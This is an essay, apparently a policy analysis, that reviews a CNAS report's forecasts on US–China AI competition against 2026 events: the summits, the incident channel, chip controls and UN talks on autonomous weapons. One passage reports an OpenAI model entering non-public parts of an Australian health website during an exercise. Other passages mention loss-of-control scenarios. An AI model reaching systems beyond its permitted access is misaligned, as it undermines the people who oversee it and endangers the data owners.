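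The record at the United Nations only partly supports this. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted by consensus an American resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, with more than 120 co-sponsors. That July it adopted a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries build their own AI capacity, with more than 140. Developing countries were evidently willing to co-sponsor American language about safety, but the American text also promised help with development, which may be what attracted them.

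The Trump administration has since largely dropped the talk of existential risk. If that talk had been the main obstacle, China's appeal should have faded. Drexel wrote in June 2026 that the administration had made some gains in spreading American technology, but that China kept considerable advantages in the Global South because of lower prices and development conditions it shares with its customers. This suggests that the tone of American speeches mattered less than he had thought, although tariffs and foreign aid cuts in the same period make it hard to isolate the effect.

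Chinese companies build data centres and fibre-optic cables across Asia, Africa and Latin America, and sell "smart city" systems that combine urban services with surveillance. Governments can also run China's open-weight models on their own machines. In CNAS's digest, Vivek Chilukuri, who directs the think tank's technology programme, describes the models as free and customisable alternatives to closed American ones. For governments worried about depending on a foreign supplier, a model they can keep is attractive whatever Washington says about risk.

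The November 2026 chip rule may do more damage than any speech about risk. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because the chips might end up in China. Qualifying customers with American headquarters are exempt, so an Indonesian company building a data centre in Jakarta needs a licence that an American company there may not. The concern about diversion is real, given how many chips may have reached Chinese firms abroad. But this unequal treatment is very close to the division between haves and have-nots that Drexel warned about, and it comes from his first recommendation, on the technical lead, rather than from safety diplomacy.

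### The council, the declarations and the fund

The report's more original proposals have made less progress. Drexel was still calling for the council at the end of June 2026, though by then he was also open to a congressional commission. His model is the President's Council on Bioethics under George W. Bush, which had no power to make rules but influenced debate through its reports. Trump re-established a council of science advisers in January 2025, but it covers all of science and technology. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, has set up its own Council on AI Ethics, which Drexel welcomes as a start.

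Laye would instead have existing agencies do more. He is probably right about questions such as how the police may use face recognition, because agencies and courts already have the authority and staff to deal with them. But no agency is responsible for working out what AI should do for democracy, which is the main question Drexel wants a council to answer. A council might not answer it well, since its members would serve a president who has his own views.

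The United States already had a military AI initiative to build on, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which it launched in 2023. More than 50 countries have endorsed it, though China has not. In 2026 Drexel still regarded it as the best example of American leadership on AI rules. The administration has also accepted more contact with Beijing than his third recommendation might suggest. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks.

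Safety work has continued under another name, much as Drexel advised. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre went on testing for dangerous capabilities, and its joint assessment of Kimi K3 shows that it still works closely with Britain.

Drexel's proposed declaration on biotechnology would cover genetics much as the 2023 declaration covered weapons. The nearest American initiative is a plan, which Trump announced at the United Nations in September 2025, to develop an AI system to help verify compliance with the ban on biological weapons. It is narrower because it would not address embryo selection or genetic enhancement. In June 2026, Drexel still listed AI-powered genomics among the areas where the United States was not using its advantages.

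The size of the techno-democracy fund depends on a procurement figure that is hard to establish. Drexel's 2026 essay gives a figure of tens of billions of dollars a year, but this covers China's whole techno-authoritarian ecosystem, which is broader than procurement. For illustration, if procurement came to $20 billion a year, the fund would need $3 billion a year; at $50 billion, it would need $7.5 billion. Even the larger sum is 1.5 per cent of the $500 billion announced for Stargate, so money is not the main obstacle. The partners would have to agree on what counts as techno-democracy, and Drexel says the United States has yet to work that out. He does not mention the fund in the 2026 essay.

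### Drexel's second thoughts

In that essay, Drexel distinguishes three ways competition might shape the values of AI. The first is breakaway dominance, where one country gets so far ahead that its values spread with its power. The second is encoded values, where countries build their values into the products they export. The third is emergent control regimes, the rules and institutions that rivals gradually develop to manage a dangerous technology. He thinks all three may happen, but that Washington pays far too much attention to the first.

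This is a considerable change from 2025, when he wanted "decisive technical superiority" and dismissed "unlikely attempts at cooperation". He now thinks it is reasonable to expect some international controls, particularly on autonomous weapons and human gene editing. Those belong to two of the domains where he had rated the potential for cooperation as low.

Drexel now supports agreements as another way of competing with China, though he is still far from trusting Beijing. He argues that nuclear diplomacy served American interests. President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953 laid the foundation for the International Atomic Energy Agency, made the United States look responsible, and pushed the Soviet Union into an expensive competition to build reactors for other countries. Later limits on the number of weapons let Washington pursue better ones at lower cost. Drexel remains scornful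 of meetings between scientists and joint safety tests with China.

Drexel's argument about encoded values also weakens the case for an American lead. American engineers designed the internet to resist central control, but being first did not preserve their values. China turned the internet into a tool for surveillance and censorship, with help from American companies. Chinese AI could lose its makers' values in the same way. Skilled users can retrain open-weight models, and Drexel says that developers can remove particular values from a system as well as add them. Chinese values may be harder to remove from a finished surveillance network than from an open-weight model.

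Two developments since June bear on Drexel's new view. Kimi K3 appeared 16 days after the essay and made a sustained, decisive American lead look even less likely. Drexel had also played down the prospect of a takeoff, in which AI improves itself faster than people could, partly because he thought researchers were becoming more sceptical of it. But in November METR found evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research, which makes it harder to rule out one country pulling far ahead.

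In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes asks how artificial general intelligence would change the balance between the United States and China. He argues that even if one country pulled ahead, having AGI would not automatically make it dominant. The country would have to apply AGI to valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, and that would not always work. For example, a laboratory might have an AI that was a brilliant engineer, but the country might lack the factories to build what it designed.

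Stokes proposes five mechanisms by which AGI could shift power: economic growth, influence over information, new military capabilities, large-scale misalignment or loss of control, and political effects at home and abroad. Loss of control could make a lead dangerous, since the first country to build AGI might also be the first to lose control of it. Drexel's 2025 summary also raises loss of control, citing NotPetya, which ended up harming the country that released it. But Drexel sees the greatest danger in China's safety culture and treats American superiority as protection.

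Stokes still wants Washington to compete with China. He recommends keeping American technology out of Chinese AI, rehearsing ways to stop China from developing AGI, and preparing to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China develops it first. But he also wants AGI on the agenda of talks with Beijing, and says policymakers should manage the tension between rivalry and coordination instead of choosing one. He adds that planning around a decisive lead is difficult because AGI may arrive gradually and out of sight, leaving neither government certain which was ahead.

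## Has cooperation with China proved as unlikely as the report expected?

When Drexel wrote, the two governments had achieved very little in their talks on AI. President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start them in San Francisco in November 2023, according to Fudan University in Shanghai, and officials met in Geneva the following May. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that technology officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, while China sent the Foreign Ministry department that handles North America. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese about American technology restrictions. The Geneva talks did not continue after the change of administration in January 2025.

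In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments only included a sentence about this in their accounts of the meeting. They did not sign an agreement, although *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (Werbach 2025) says they did. The statement had no means of verification, and neither government had said it wanted to automate the decision. In mid-2026, the Asia Society still described it as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. Drexel therefore had good reason to be pessimistic in April 2025.

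### The three summits of 2026

Donald Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. At the first summit, they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman quoted in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Trump told reporters that they had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails". The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia's chips with Xi* (2026) reports that when asked which guardrails, he answered, "Standard guardrails that we talk about all the time."

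In CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two countries would set up a safety protocol, and that Washington could hold such talks because it was "in the lead". Drexel, by contrast, had wanted a US lead because he expected talks to fail.

On 20 September, four days before Trump and Xi met in Washington, Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan. Bessent kept chip export controls out of the proposal, and Beijing had not yet said whether it would accept, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Trump seemed to expect little from the talks on AI. On the morning of the meeting, he said that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and that China did too (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China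 AI Guardrails*, 2026).

Two days later both governments announced that they would create the channel. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In a fact sheet, the White House also announced a dialogue on risks and benefits that would next meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The White House said there that China had agreed to use "super intelligence", or SI, the Trump administration's preferred term for AI in general, but China's Foreign Ministry called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

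The Shenzhen summit on 19 November added less to US–China cooperation on AI than some headlines suggested. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. Trump, speaking at the regional summit there, opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the Chinese Foreign Ministry also reported that Trump called for cooperation on AI, but that the ministry's account described no specific safety mechanism.

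BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) bases its headline on an interview Trump gave to NBC. He said both leaders thought it good to have at least minimum guardrails but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. This was a shared sentiment rather than an agreement, because it set no defined rule that either government could break.

The next day Bessent made the more important announcement that the leaders had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. This would go well beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Xinhua's account of the meeting mentions no such agreement, only Xi's general remark about human control.

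Bessent's wording also shifted from "any military decisions" to "major" military actions and operations. Under the narrower wording, a commander could order an attack and let a swarm of drones choose every target, because a human would still have been involved in launching it.

### Do the dialogue and the channel work?

Neither had visibly started work by the eve of the Shenzhen summit. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that the governments had not announced a date for the dialogue's next session. They also had not said who would staff the channel, which incidents they would report, or what the country receiving an alert should do. Bessent had told an audience in New York a week earlier that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, but neither Xinhua's account of the summit nor Reuters' report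 of his interview afterwards mentions a session.

He had also set out an American agenda in that speech. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. China's public summary of the September agreement listed neither subject.

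The lack of a threshold for reporting incidents is a practical problem. In June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics website during an internal exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed individual patients' records. If an American model did the same to a Chinese ministry, Washington might consider it too minor to report, while Beijing might see an attack by American intelligence. Christopher LaRoche, in a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cited by EconoTimes, fears this kind of confusion and argues that the countries need shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond.

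Cold War history suggests that these details can follow later. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and promised only in 1971 to notify each other immediately of accidents that might detonate a nuclear weapon. The record between Washington and Beijing is less encouraging. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, so a better telephone line would not have helped.

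### The United Nations and autonomous weapons

On 21 November, two days after the Shenzhen summit, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to draft a text, and that the conference did not decide whether the text would be legally binding. The United States had proposed taking five years to reach a nonbinding agreement. Russia has also resisted binding rules.

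China has sounded more willing for years, but the ban it has proposed is narrow. In a 2022 paper for the same UN talks, it proposed prohibiting "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. It described these as lethal systems that operate without human control from start to finish, that nobody can stop once they have started, that kill indiscriminately, and that can evolve beyond what people expect. Few armed forces would want such a weapon, so the ban would let China keep most of the autonomous weapons it might plausibly build.

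These talks take place under a convention whose members decide by consensus, so neither Washington nor Beijing blocked the decision. That is a modest form of cooperation, and either could still block the final text.

### How accurate was the forecast?

Drexel rated the prospects for "substantive" or "meaningful" cooperation without defining either word or setting a date, so whether his forecast has held depends on what kind of cooperation he meant. Talks require only that officials attend, while a hotline also requires them to respond when the other side calls. A government that breaks a political statement risks its reputation. A binding and verifiable limit would require each country to give something up and let the other confirm that it had.

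By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed on a dialogue and a hotline. Before Drexel's report came out, both had published one political statement, at Lima. The American side had also described a second. The two countries had no binding limits on AI.

| Domain | Drexel's rating of the potential for cooperation | What the two countries had agreed by early December 2026 | How the rating looks |
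|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict norms | Low | Human involvement in military decisions, according to Bessent; joining UN work on rules for autonomous weapons | Slightly too pessimistic |
| State power | Negligible | Nothing announced at the summits | Right |
| Emerging bioethics | Low | Nothing announced at the summits | Right so far |
| Catastrophic risks | Medium-low | A dialogue and an incident channel, announced by both governments | About right |

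Drexel got the order of the domains largely right. He rated catastrophic risks the most open to cooperation, and both governments have publicly made a new commitment in that domain. An incident channel also fits his advice to continue safety diplomacy, though he advised doing so discreetly and two presidents announced the channel at a state visit.

Drexel's rating for conflict norms looks the weakest. If China confirms what Bessent described, the two powers will have reached a political understanding in a domain where Drexel had seen limited prospects. By June 2026 he had become more hopeful about controls on autonomous weapons and human gene editing, though the official accounts of the 2026 summits do not support his hopes for gene editing. Drexel said cooperation on genetics was unlikely "at least between governments", so a private agreement among scientists would not prove him wrong.

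The two countries might cooperate on state power in a way that Drexel would dislike. Werbach points out that the Trump administration has consolidated federal data and that its immigration officers are using facial recognition more. He suggests that Washington and Beijing could work together to resist international limits on such uses and share information between their police forces. In Shenzhen, Xi praised the two countries' existing cooperation against online fraud and on returning illegal immigrants, though Xinhua did not connect either with AI. Drexel assumed that the two governments would have opposite aims in this area. They may need a deal less than he thought, because each can already expand surveillance without the other's help.

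### Is China the intransigent party?

Drexel's argument for American superiority relies on what he called China's "diplomatic intransigence". In the public record of 2026, however, the United States refuses rules most openly. A year earlier, Werbach described the Trump administration as "aggressively dismissing global governance for AI". In September, Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, and in November he again opposed global regulation. Xi, by contrast, used a July appearance in Shanghai to call for shared governance rules and technical standards. At the White House in September, he said the two leading AI powers had a responsibility to keep the technology under human control, as Moneycontrol Hindi's *'AI इंसानों के कंट्रोल में रहे'* (2026) reported.

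This does not mean China would accept strict limits. Xi's statements are general, and he risks little by calling for rules while Trump is certain to reject them. His statements also appeal to developing countries that want a say in how the world governs AI. Beijing can quickly withdraw from safety talks over an unrelated dispute, as it did in July 2024, when it suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States to protest American arms sales to Taiwan. The proposal for an incident channel came from Bessent, not a Chinese official, and Trump claimed that Beijing shared his wish to leave AI as it was.

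The evidence fits reluctance on both sides better than Chinese intransigence. This matters for Drexel's conclusion, because if Beijing were the only obstacle, an American government that wanted agreements might have no option but to outcompete China. But some obstacles are in Washington, and an American president could remove those without any Chinese concession, for example by offering a specific exchange of test results on dangerous capabilities. China's answer would be much better evidence of its intentions than another speech about human control.

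### Are the agreements worth anything?

Sceptics can read 2026 as proving the report right. The two countries have held three summits but still have no public definition of an incident. PBS News' *WATCH LIVE* (2026) noted criticism that Xi's state visit was "heavy on pomp and light on substance". On 16 November, three days before the two presidents met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened its chip controls again. Bessent himself said that the two countries "should harbor no illusions" about their differences.

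A deeper reason to expect little cooperation is that both governments have uses for dangerous AI systems. In the week of the May summit, Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) noted that both countries were testing how well the most advanced models could carry out cyberattacks, potentially against each other. Werbach makes the same point about intelligence work. An AI system that can find an unknown software flaw, or persuade an official to spy, is useful to the government that has it, even though it would be dangerous in a rival's hands. Neither government is likely to give up such a system, however much both fear an accident.

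That shared fear supports a more hopeful reading. Werbach argued in November 2025, six months before the Beijing summit, that both countries had a stake in preventing advanced AI from acting in ways its makers did not intend. He compared this with the Cold War, when enemy superpowers worked together to prevent accidental nuclear escalation. By September 2026, worries about catastrophic risks to humanity had put AI at the top of the summit agenda, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Trump had made winning the AI race a central aim, and his administration had spent more than a year denouncing AI regulation. Yet it proposed an alert system to Beijing, so the incentive to cooperate on accidents must be fairly strong.

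The talks have also continued through some difficult weeks. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the Shenzhen meeting went ahead despite the new chip rule and the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, over a relationship with an alleged Chinese spy. Analysts cited by CBS News found no breakthrough in September but valued the new working groups because the groups could help keep disputes from escalating. EconoTimes also cites Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, another Washington think tank, who said that cooperation might start with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information but warned that distrust between the governments could hinder progress.

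Both readings of the agreements are accurate, but they rest on different standards for what an agreement should achieve. The dialogue and the channel do not restrict any model, chip or weapon, so they give no evidence that China or the United States would accept a limit on its own capabilities. Drexel's doubts about that remain sound, but he undervalued more modest agreements. His own example of a runaway system, NotPetya, spread around the world within hours. With a prompt warning from the country where such a system originated, others could disconnect their networks before it reached them and learn that they were not under deliberate attack. China's poor safety culture, which Drexel considered a bigger danger than any gap in diplomacy, makes such a warning more valuable.

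Its value is still mostly potential and depends on decisions that neither government has announced. Trump and Xi are due to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. The Chinese account of that meeting will be worth checking for any mention of the agreement on military AI, because Beijing published the sentence on nuclear weapons in 2024.
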